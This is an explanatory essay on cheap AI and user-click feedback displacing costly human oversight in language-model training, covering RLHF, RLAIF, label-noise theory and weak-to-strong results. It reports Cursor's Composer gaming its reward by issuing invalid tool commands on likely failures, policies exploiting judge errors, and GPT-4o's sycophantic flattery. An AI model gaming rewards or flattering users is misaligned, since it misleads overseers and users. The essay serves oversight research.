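# When cheap, weaker oversight replaces expensive, stronger oversight in AI training

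## What is being replaced, and what is the argument?

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue a passage but doesn't reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. Much of this work consists of judging the model's outputs and adjusting the model to make outputs like the good ones more likely. Here, "oversight", "feedback" and "supervision" all mean any process that supplies those judgements and feeds them into training. A label is a single judgement, such as a class, a score or a choice between two answers.

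At first people had to supply the labels. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2026) writes that no other source was good enough until models improved. Developers can now choose between strong labels, which are accurate but expensive and come from careful people, and weak labels, which are cheaper and less accurate and often come from another AI model. One argument is that developers will choose weak labels even where strong ones would have produced a safer model.

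### One answer's way through training

Lambert reproduces a training prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibit on ancient mysteries, each from a different culture and period. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers. A judge of some kind gives each answer a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward answers less likely, and the process repeats with the next batch of prompts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's training in the same terms, with several reward signals at once for correctness, safety, and whether users like the answers.

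The standard way of producing that reward comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI work behind InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors. For some 13,000 prompts the policy learned from demonstrations, which are model answers to imitate. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the policy's own answers, and each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, records that answer A beat answer B. (Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs.) From the pairs the team trained a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score *r*, fitted so that

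P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, a contractor would pick A half the time, and if A scores one point higher, about 73% of the time. Training then adjusted the policy to score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations. This whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

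In that last step, the reward model scored 256,000 outputs without anyone reading them. It agreed with the contractors whose choices it was trained on about 72% of the time, roughly as often as they agreed with one another. So RLHF had already replaced an expensive judge with a cheap one for most of the work, though humans still supplied the data the cheap judge learned from.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, removes much of that remainder. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the term in its 2022 work on Constitutional AI, where a model compares answers using written principles. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) described a simple version in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They showed an off-the-shelf language model a text and two candidate answers, asked which was better, and recorded the probability it assigned to each. Because such models tend to favour an answer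 for its position, they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the results. They then trained a reward model on these labels, as they would on human ones. In a second version, they dropped the reward model and had the AI judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. This also avoids staleness, in which a reward model trained on the early policy's outputs becomes less dependable as the policy moves away from them.

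More recent training often gives the AI judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for each prompt. The rubric for the curator's prompt has ten criteria, ranging from "exactly five distinct artifacts" to conveying a sense of mystery.

### From expert review to user clicks

Expert review is one of the more expensive kinds of oversight. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, people from the relevant occupation compared finished deliverables without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts still agreed only 71% of the time.

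AI judges cost less than paid raters, though how much less depends on the question. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Both prices are lower for simple classification. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a crowd worker's label cost 8.3 cents and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. AI judges also save time because they can answer during the training run. By Lambert's account, a typical preference-data contract runs six weeks with weekly deliveries, and buyers must book raters for mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

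The accuracy of AI judges is harder to pin down because it varies so much with what they have to decide. *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, gave its AI grader explicit pass/fail criteria. The grader agreed with human raters on 96.2% of them, while human raters agreed with each other on 99.8%. (Agreement by chance would be about 58%.) *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared how people and GPT-5.4 ranked pieces of work by overall quality. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the correlation was 0.200 when both used rubrics and 0.375 when both compared pieces directly. The two benchmarks used different tasks and graders, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the gap, but the gap is a good reason to distrust any single figure for AI judge accuracy.

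Automatic checks cost little more than computing time. A program can run tests on a piece of code or compare the answer to a sum with the known answer, and it is usually right about such narrow questions. It could also count the curator's five artifacts, but it couldn't check whether they would interest a visitor.

User reactions are the cheapest source of feedback. The code editor Cursor's Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%, so the policy learns to show nothing below that point. Releasing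 a new version and collecting the user responses for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This feedback has an advantage over a hired expert's judgment because it comes from the person who wanted the code, but it records only whether they accepted the suggestion at that moment, so it misses a bug that surfaces a month later.

### Three ways for a label to be weaker

Suppose a judge's score for an answer equals the answer's true quality plus an error. Random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, vary from one label to the next and average out over many labels. Systematic errors lean the same way every time, so if raters tend to favour long answers, hiring more of them won't remove the bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI preference data "low-noise and high-bias". If that is right, an accuracy figure leaves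 out most of what a developer needs to know, because two judges can each be right 80% of the time while one makes mostly random errors and the other mostly systematic ones.

The third weakness is that the judge is easy to exploit, which appears only once a policy trains against it. Alignment researchers at Anthropic compare the policy to a student who is more intelligent than their teacher and learns to write what earns marks, even when the student knows it is wrong. In their notation, R is the reward the judge gives and R* is the reward a perfect judge would give. The danger arises when the policy can predict the gap, R − R*, and exploit it.

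Cursor saw a small case of this while training Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the training system originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Presumably few people would have noticed this flaw by checking the reward against ordinary outputs beforehand. Figures like *MKA*'s 96.2% call for the same caution, because they measure a judge's agreement with people on outputs that no policy had optimized to score well with that judge.

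### The per-action oversight budget

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that people think too much about AI actions no human could ever understand. The more common trouble, on this view, will be actions that a human could understand after a long investigation, in such numbers that nobody can afford the investigations. What matters then is the per-action oversight budget:

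budget per action = total spending on oversight ÷ number of outputs to be judged.

The number of outputs to judge at each training step has grown, and so has their length. InstructGPT's training had 512 outputs per step, as did one run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 16 answers to each of 32 questions. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of Chinese models, describes about 25,000 per step, with 16 answers to each of 1,568 prompts. InstructGPT's responses were limited to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those in *MiMo-V2.6* average 110,000 to 150,000, about the length of a novel.

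Lambert mentions $500,000 as the size of a smaller data contract. Spread over InstructGPT's 256,000 scored outputs, that would be nearly $2 each, enough for a cheap human label. Spread over the outputs from a hundred steps at the newer scale, it would be about 20 cents each, though those outputs take far longer to read. If an expert spent an hour on every output, a single step would take about 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

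The budget is only an average, though, so a developer can spend it unevenly, giving most outputs only a cheap score and a few an afternoon of expert review. Shlegeris also separates throughput, the number of labels that a given sum buys, from latency, the wait for each one. More money can increase throughput without reducing latency. Latency matters because a label that arrives a week later describes a policy that training has already changed.

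### The argument and what would count against it

The case for expecting cheap oversight to win has four premises.

1. Training needs ever more labels.
2. Cheap labels are good enough on what developers measure.
3. Developers choose between methods by measured results.
4. What goes unmeasured, including some safety properties, is lost.

The batch sizes above fit the first premise, but they count outputs that need a score, and one reward model trained on a fixed set of human labels can score any number of outputs. The premise would fail if the best training runs came to depend on fewer, more expensive labels, a possibility Shlegeris raises.

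The second premise is the easiest to test. A developer can train two copies of a policy, spending the same sum on many weak labels for one and fewer strong labels for the other. Mallen and Belrose study this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. If the copy trained on strong labels consistently did better on developers' own tests, the premise would be false. The comparison needs a reference judge, a stronger judge that took no part in the training, because when similar AI judges both train and evaluate a model, a fault they share can raise the training reward and the test score together. Lambert notes that AI feedback is even more common in evaluating models than in training them.

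Evidence against the third premise would be developers paying for human judgement, or holding back a release, even when their metrics show no need for it. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. Automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI said that the update's combined changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this tendency in check, and that none of the tests it used to decide on deployment tracked the tendency. The company has since promised to let qualitative doubts block a launch even when the numbers look good. If it keeps that promise,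 the third premise will need weakening.

The GPT-4o update also partly fits the fourth premise, but users could see the lost property for themselves, which is why it came back so quickly. The premise is most worrying for properties users can't see, such as whether a model hides its mistakes. It also has the largest gap in its reasoning of any of the premises, because training doesn't automatically destroy whatever it fails to reward. A property can survive because it correlates with something developers measure, or because nothing in training works against it. Testing models afterwards for properties nobody had been tracking would show, case by case, whether those properties had survived. If models trained on cheap labels kept passing these tests, displacement might be harmless.

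Displacement means that a cheap method takes over the work of an expensive one. Much of what looks like displacement is mixed use. Lee and colleagues point out that even Constitutional AI trained its reward model on human and AI preferences together. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a different work from Lambert's book, notes that many systems that rely on AI feedback keep some human supervision to anchor quality. Lambert finds that AI-written answers have largely replaced human demonstrations, while leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. People may also stop rating answers and instead write the rubrics that an AI judge uses to rate them. AI has then displaced people from the labelling, but human judgement still enters the training on the points that the rubrics cover.

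## Why can many poor labels teach more than a few good ones?

Suppose 55% of answers that cite a source are good, and a developer wants to find out whether such answers are more often good than bad. If each "good" label counts as +1 and each "bad" label as −1, perfect labels will average 0.10. A judge that is right 70% of the time will call 52% of the answers good (70% of the good ones plus 30% of the bad ones), so its labels will average 0.04. The random scatter in either average is about 1/√n for *n* labels. To put the average two units of scatter above zero, the developer needs 400 perfect labels or 2,500 of the poor ones.

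The 0.4 by which the signal shrank is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the judge's accuracy: out of every ten labels, three wrong ones cancel three right ones and leave four. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the shrinkage, so

*n* labels of accuracy *a* ≈ *n*(2*a* − 1)² perfect labels,

and dividing by the cost *c* of a label gives

value per dollar = (2*a* − 1)² / *c*.

This holds for yes/no labels when the true answers are about evenly split and the judge's errors don't depend on what it is judging.

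A label that is 90% accurate and costs $1 gives the equivalent of 0.8² = 0.64 perfect labels per dollar. One that is 70% accurate and costs $0.10 gives 0.4² / 0.10 = 1.6, or 2.5 times as much. In the citation example, the developer would pay $625 for enough of the better labels and $250 for enough of the worse ones. A ten-cent label gives the same value per dollar as the better label if it is about 63% accurate. At prices closer to Lambert's estimates, a dollar for a human label and a cent for an AI one, the AI label would need to be only 54% accurate to match it.

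Because of the square, a label's value also drops sharply as the judge's accuracy approaches 50%. A label from a judge who is right 60% of the time is worth 0.04 of a perfect one, and at 55% it is worth only 0.01. If a judge's accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, each label must cost one-sixteenth as much to be equally good value.

The formula also depends on an even split between good and bad answers. If 90% of the answers are good, perfect labels vary little, while poor labels still vary a lot because of their mistakes. The 70% label is then worth about 0.06 of a perfect one and the 90% label about 0.39, so the cheap label's advantage per dollar falls from 2.5 times to 1.6. When 99% of answers are good, the advantage almost disappears. The formula therefore overstates the value of cheap labels for measuring rare failures, which include many safety failures.

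### When the errors lean one way

A systematic error doesn't shrink as labels accumulate. To see what that does to the comparison, take the simplest possible task, estimating the average score of some group of answers. Assume individual scores have a variance of 1 whichever judge gives them, and that the strong judge is right on average while the weak judge's scores are off by *b* on average. A budget *B* buys *B*/*c* labels, so the expected squared error of the estimate is

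strong labels: *c*ₛ / *B*

weak labels: *b*² + *c*_w / *B*.

At small budgets the weak labels win because there are more of them. The strong labels win once the budget exceeds

*B** = (*c*ₛ − *c*_w) / *b*².

With the same prices, $1 and $0.10, and a bias of 0.05 (a twentieth of the typical spread between scores), the crossover is 0.90 / 0.0025 = $360.

| Budget | Squared error, weak labels | Squared error, strong labels |
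|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.0125 | 0.1000 |
| $100 | 0.0035 | 0.0100 |
| $360 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |
| $1,000 | 0.0026 | 0.0010 |
| $10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |

(Giving the two judges the 90% and 70% accuracies from before, instead of equal variance, moves the crossover only to $375.)

So a larger budget favours the accurate labels, because no amount of spending on the weak ones gets the error below 0.0025, which $400 of strong labels would match. The size of the bias matters more than the prices. The crossover rises to $9,000 with a bias of 0.01 and falls to about $22 with a bias of 0.2.

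The $360 crossover is for learning a single number, but a reward model has to learn many things about what makes an answer good. Strong labels are therefore not always the better choice, even for a developer with millions to spend. If the model had to learn a thousand things, and evidence about one didn't help with the others, the crossover would be $360,000. On those assumptions, strong labels would be the better choice for the $500,000 data contract that Lambert describes only if the model had fewer than about 1,400 separate things to learn. Nobody knows the real number, so the crossover has to be measured. A developer may also be able to buy a few strong labels, estimate *b* from them, and subtract it.

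### The theory of learning from noisy examples

Angluin and Laird set out the basic mathematical model of learning from noisy labels in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). Their example is a customs official learning to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official searches every traveller and so learns whether each one is labelled a smuggler or not. The official then picks a rule from a list of *N* candidates. The aim is to have a probability of at least 1 − δ of picking a rule that is wrong about at most a fraction ε of travellers.

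If every label is correct, the official can keep any rule that fits all the examples. Wrong labels break this method, because one overlooked stash can eliminate the true rule. Angluin and Laird let each label flip independently with probability η, which must be below one half, and have the official choose the rule with the fewest disagreements. The true rule disagrees with the labels at a rate of η, only when the label is wrong. A rule that misjudges a fraction *d* of travellers disagrees at a rate of

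η + *d*(1 − 2η).

Every unacceptable rule therefore disagrees more often than the true one, by at least ε(1 − 2η), and the official needs enough travellers to detect this gap. About (2 / ε²(1 − 2η)²) × ln(2*N*/δ) are sufficient. Since accuracy is *a* = 1 − η, the factor 1 − 2η equals 2*a* − 1, which again appears squared.

The paper's official is content to be right about 80% of travellers and wants to be 98% sure that training will achieve this. With 1,000 candidate rules, the bound is about 900 travellers if a tenth of the labels are wrong and 3,600 if three-tenths are. The official doesn't have to know the error rate in advance, because it can be estimated from the lowest rate at which any rule disagrees with the labels. However, Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable even when the rules are very simple, so there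 may be no practical way to extract the information in the labels.

Later work showed that the squared penalty is unavoidable. In *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (1998), Gentile and Helmbold compared the information a learner needs to identify the right rule with the information one noisy example can provide. The information per example shrinks with (1 − 2η)² as the error rate η approaches one half, and no algorithm can learn more than its examples contain. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* found that a number of examples proportional to 1/Δ² is enough, apart from logarithmic factors, where Δ is one half minus η.

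### Neural networks and wrong labels

These results cover idealised learners, and a neural network might memorise its wrong labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested this on image recognition by adding randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones. On the handwritten-digit set MNIST, a network still reached over 90% accuracy with 100 random labels for each clean one. At that ratio about 11 labels in 101 are right, when guessing would give about 10. On harder image sets the networks tolerated less noise. They reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels per clean one, and 70% on ImageNet with five. The ImageNet figure counts an answer as right if the true class was among the network's top five guesses.

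They attribute the networks' tolerance of noise to the cancelling described above. Training averages the adjustments from a batch of examples. Adjustments from random labels point in all directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels point the same way, so larger batches made the networks more tolerant.

The experiment also gives a rough check on the squared rule. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed 2,000 clean labels when each came with ten random ones, and 10,000 when each came with fifty. The total number of labels therefore rose from 22,000 to 510,000, a factor of about 23. The share of informative labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, for which the squared rule predicts a factor of about 21.

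Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors in which some wrong labels were more likely than others. The network tolerated these errors until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. They didn't test errors that depend on the particular image, such as those of a rater who misreads every sloppy 7. They also found that clean labels always worked better than the same number of noisy ones, so noisy labels are worth accepting only if you can get more of them.

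A developer may not need special methods to handle wrong labels. *Label Noise* (2024) proved that, under certain conditions on the data, training as though every label were correct is close to the best any method can guarantee. A simple classifier trained this way, using features that a network had learned without labels, achieved the best result at the time on a benchmark of mislabelled images.

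### Another example or another opinion

Someone with a hundred cheap labels to buy can spread them over a hundred examples or get several opinions on each of a smaller number. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out what the extra opinions are worth. If three labellers are each right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

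*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

If three labellers are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. With five, it is right 84% of the time. By the value formula, the 78% label is worth about 0.32 of a perfect label, while three 70% labels on three different examples are worth 0.48 together. If examples cost nothing, it should be better to label more examples once each than to label the same example repeatedly.

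Many poor labels didn't always teach more than a few good ones in experiments. Sheng and colleagues trained decision trees on 12 datasets with artificial errors in the labels. On a dataset for classifying mushrooms, labeling new examples worked better than relabeling old ones when labels were 80% accurate and the tree started from 50 examples. But when labels were 60% accurate and the tree started from 100 examples, relabeling worked better. The value formula is based on the information in the labels, so it holds only if the learner can extract that information, and a decision tree apparently can't when the labels are very noisy.

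Whether to label many examples once or fewer examples several times can depend on the learning algorithm. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) had the model being trained estimate each worker's reliability from how often the worker disagreed with it, then give more weight to reliable workers. They proved that one label per example is the best use of a fixed budget when workers are at least 82.5% accurate, and in their experiments it stayed best far below that. In one test on CIFAR-10, only a fifth of the simulated workers were reliable and the rest guessed. An older algorithm improved as the number of labels per image went from one to five, while theirs did best with one. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) found on MNIST that relabelling mattered more as noise increased, so it isn't settled whether one label per example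 is best for ordinary training methods.

The cost of obtaining an example also affects whether it is worth labelling more than once. When an example cost three times as much as a label, and labels were 60% accurate, Sheng and colleagues found that five labels per example worked better than one on nearly all of the 12 datasets. Average accuracy was 73.7% when all examples were relabelled in turn, and 79.5% when extra labels went to examples where both the existing labels and the model were uncertain. Examples may also be becoming more expensive than labels in language-model training, since an output of 110,000 tokens can easily cost more to produce than a quick verdict on it.

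But asking the same AI judge five times is unlikely to give five independent opinions, because if it misreads an answer once, it will probably misread it again. Sheng and colleagues expected real labellers to make correlated errors and listed this as a limitation of their work. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026), a more recent case for repeated labelling, also assumes that errors are rare and independent, and is meant for expert annotators.

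### Errors that depend on the case

Angluin and Laird included a counterexample to their own result. It has two kinds of item, and the correct rule is to say yes to both. Item A makes up 10% of the examples, and its labels are wrong 60% of the time. Item B makes up 90%, and its labels are wrong 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, just under half, so the correct rule disagrees with that share of them. The rule "yes to B, no to A" disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will choose the wrong one, and more examples will only make that choice more certain.

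The same can happen with a judge that looks much better. Suppose an AI judge of computer code is right 90% of the time overall, but 5% of the code contains a subtle security hole and the judge gets 60% of those cases wrong. By the value formula, each of its labels is worth 0.64 of a perfect one. But on the code with security holes, its labels are worse than no labels, because they teach the opposite of the truth.

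Label errors that depend on the case aren't always harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review, treats as standard a formula for preference labels in which errors are more likely when two answers are closer in score. If one answer scores three points higher, raters prefer it 95% of the time, and if it scores 0.2 higher, 55% of the time. Raters favour the better answer more often than not in both cases, so a model trained on close pairs learns slowly but still in the right direction. By the value formula, a label on the closer pair carries about an eightieth as much information. A developer whose policy has become consistent in quality may therefore need far more labels to tell its answers apart.

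Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when errors slow reinforcement learning and when they reverse it. They studied a judge that passes or fails each answer, and a training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. Everything turns on

*J* = (share of correct answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass).

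For a judge equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, *J* equals 2*a* − 1. If *p* is the policy's share of wrong answers and σ is the spread of rewards, *p* changes at a rate proportional to

−(*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)².

When *J* is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only delays this. When *J* is zero the policy learns nothing, and when it is negative the wrong answers take over. Training a small model to write Python with artificial errors in the reward gave the same pattern. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. High accuracy in a judge doesn't guarantee a positive *J*. If 90% of a policy's answers are correct, a judge that passes everything is 90% accurate but has a *J* of zero.

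Real errors seem to do more harm than this theory suggests. Earlier studies had reported that models trained on entirely wrong answers to mathematics problems did nearly as well as models trained on right ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) rechecked the data behind one such finding and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were correct. With those removed, accuracy was 8 to 10% lower than with clean data, and no better than when the model was rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. When only a tenth of the answers were wrong, accuracy was about 1.5% lower than with clean data.

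The two papers can be reconciled because they deal with different kinds of error. Rad and colleagues treat errors as random each time the judge scores an answer, whereas mistakes in the mathematics data are permanent. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, the correct answer always fails and one particular wrong answer always passes, so *J* is negative for that problem even if its average across problems is well above zero. Zhu and Kang also tested a correction designed for independent errors, using the true error rate, and it didn't reliably help. The wrong answers had come from the same model before training, which made them easy for the model to find again, and it earned about two and a half times as much reward on the wrong data as on the clean data.

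The researchers found similar losses with mistakes that people had made. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, corrected the 62% that contained errors, and trained five models on each version. Training on the uncorrected version lowered accuracy by between 5.7% and 12.1%. This is good evidence that real annotation errors reduce accuracy, but both versions had the same 600 examples. The argument for cheap labels is that the money saved buys more of them, and this experiment doesn't test whether a few thousand uncorrected examples would have worked as well as the 600 corrected ones.

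### When the policy chooses what gets judged

Angluin and Laird noted that their model suits situations where a reliable process selects the examples and a separate, noisy one labels them, as with the customs official, who doesn't decide who gets off the boat. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the outputs that the judge scores, so errors that were rare in a test before training can become common during it. Rad and colleagues note that the judge's error rates may drift as the policy changes, so a positive *J* at the start doesn't guarantee a positive *J* later.

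The closest match in the older theory is adversarial noise, where an opponent chooses which examples to corrupt and how. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many learning algorithms can overcome random errors at any rate clearly below one half, given enough data, but that under adversarial noise, the noise rate is roughly the lowest error rate any learner can reach. A learner aiming for 5% error can tolerate 40% random errors, but it has no guarantee of success if an opponent controls 5% of the examples.

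A policy differs from the adversary in the theory because it isn't trying to corrupt the training, and the penalty for drifting from its starting point limits how far it can go in exploiting the judge's mistakes. It could be worse in one respect, because the adversary controls a fixed share of the examples, while nothing fixes the share in which the policy exploits the judge. That share depends on how hard the developer trains against the judge, which the value-per-dollar formula leaves out.

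## Where does the balance fall when costs are measured?

Angluin and Laird's learner starts with a list of candidate rules and no information about which one is right. A developer's model has already been trained on a large part of the internet, so it may already be able to produce the right answers and need labels only to learn which task people want it to do. Such a model could become more accurate than the labels it was trained on, which would make weak labels more useful than the formulas imply.

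Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. A second copy of the larger model learned from correct labels, to show the best result they could expect. They scored the student by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

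(student − weak teacher) / (copy with correct labels − weak teacher),

where each term is an accuracy. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the copy with correct labels 90%, a student that is right 75% of the time has recovered half the gap.

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, recovery was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Reward models are trained to make this prediction, so the 10% figure is the most relevant one for RLHF.

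The language results improved when Burns and colleagues changed the training to let the student keep its own confident answers where they conflicted with the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, median recovery rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. Without this change, copying was a problem when teacher and student were far apart: the student's accuracy on the preference task rose at first, then fell before the first pass through the data was over. But more weak labels can also help. In a synthetic experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student with 75 weak labels stayed close to its teacher's accuracy, while one with 2,000 overtook it. Perhaps a student needs a certain number of labels to learn the task, and after that mostly learns the teacher's habits.

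Burns and colleagues warned that their results may overstate how well weak labels work. GPT-4's pretraining text probably included human answers to similar questions, which would make the relevant knowledge easy to elicit. GPT-4 also hadn't been trained to imitate small models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, including the rater's mistakes.

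Later work looked at which errors students pick up. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to differences between what teacher and student have learned, and Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that a teacher's accuracy doesn't by itself determine how useful it is. They give two cases with a simplified, linear student. The teachers' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The outcome depends on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest error. If it can't, training filters that error out. Developers can't tell which case applies from unlabelled data, however much they have, but they can from a fairly small set of correct labels.

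Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used correct labels to decide which weak ones to keep. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each of the teacher's answers was right, and gave the student only the highest-scoring answers. A 13-billion-parameter student reached 74.7% on general-knowledge questions with unfiltered weak labels, 80.9% with filtered ones and 81.2% with correct ones. Its teacher was right 43.1% of the time. The filter added only about a point for a 14-billion-parameter student, because unfiltered labels already came within a point of correct ones. The filter must be trained on correct labels. These can come from a different benchmark, but the filter worked less well when the question format changed too.

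### When both kinds of label are for sale

A smaller experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests that weak labels and correct labels may work well together. A simple classifier, trained with correct labels on a model's internal activations, was right 72% of the time. This rose to 78% when the model had first been trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

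Mallen and Belrose priced combinations of weak and strong labels in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024). They turned seven language benchmarks into yes/no questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. The benchmarks' own answers served as strong labels and were priced at $1 each. Weak labels came from a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 and were priced at $0.10 each. The student was Llama-3 8B, which is about 16 times larger. It trained on weak labels until it stopped improving on held-out examples, then on a separate set of strong labels. The held-out examples counted towards the budget.

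The "dollars" here are notional units, each equal to the cost of one strong label. Mallen and Belrose had in mind problems where that cost is orders of magnitude more than a real dollar. If an expert charged $200 per label, the $1,024 budget would be about $205,000 in real money.

Averaged over five of the tasks, buying only weak labels was best for budgets up to $64, because the student couldn't get enough labels of any kind to finish learning. At $256 and $512, it was best to buy enough weak labels for the student to learn what it could from them and spend the rest on strong ones. From about $1,024, it was best to buy only strong labels. The crossover formula predicts this shift from quantity to quality as budgets grow.

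The table gives the best results at each budget, averaged over three tasks. In the third column, the student's prompts also included two worked examples each. The last column converts the share of labels into a share of spending.

| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with examples in prompt | Weak share of labels | Weak share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
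| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% | about 47% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

At around $1,000, the best mixture still includes some weak labels when results are averaged over three tasks, but none when they are averaged over five. The difference in spending is small, since weak labels account for only about 4% of the total in the three-task case.

These budgets exclude the cost of training the weak labeller, which learned from 8,000 correct labels. At $1 each, those labels would have cost more than the largest budget in the table. Excluding that cost is reasonable if the developer can use an existing labeller, such as an off-the-shelf AI judge, but not if experts have to train one for the task.

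In practice, AI labels often cost far less than a tenth as much as human labels, but Mallen and Belrose found that the overall pattern wasn't very sensitive to the price of weak labels. That makes sense, because a lower price stops mattering once the student has learned all it can from them. The quality of the weak labels matters more. When a version of Qwen-1.5 with 4 billion parameters did the labelling, weak labels alone worked better and there was less to gain from mixing them with strong ones.

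Larger students may also need fewer strong labels. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, 1,024 strong labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts. If larger models do need fewer, displacement should become less attractive as models grow, because almost any developer can afford ten expert labels. But the evidence is weak, since it comes from three models on one benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini had already been through post-training, which may have made it unusually easy to train. The experiments also test how well labels bring out knowledge that a model already has. A model that has to learn something new, such as a hospital's unpublished procedures, would probably need many more labels.

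### The best mixture depends on the task

The thresholds of $64 and $1,024 are unlikely to apply to other tasks. In *Full or Weak annotations?*, Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues (2023) studied image segmentation, where a network marks which object each pixel belongs to. A person needs over three minutes to outline the objects in an ordinary photograph, far longer than to give the whole image a label such as "contains a bus". The researchers priced a full outline at 12 whole-image labels and compared ten ways of splitting a budget, with 50% to 95% going to outlines.

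No division of the budget between outlines and whole-image labels was best for every dataset. Spending 90% on outlines worked best for scans of the retina but poorly for underwater photographs. On a set of everyday photographs, spending 95% on outlines did well at small budgets but worse than average once the budget passed the price of 25,000 whole-image labels. Larger budgets therefore favoured the cheap labels, the reverse of what Mallen and Belrose found. One likely reason is that these networks started from random parameters, so whole-image labels could teach them basic visual features, whereas Llama-3 had already been pretrained. Whole-image labels are also vague rather than wrong, so buying more of them doesn't reinforce a mistake.

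Because nobody knows the best division in advance, Gamazo Tejero and colleagues spent the budget in eight instalments. Before each instalment, they trained networks on different subsets of the labels they already had and used the results to estimate which kind of label to buy next. Their method came close to the best fixed division on most datasets. It fell behind on the underwater photographs at larger budgets, where accuracy didn't grow with the amount of data as they had assumed.

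### Prices and results for preference labels

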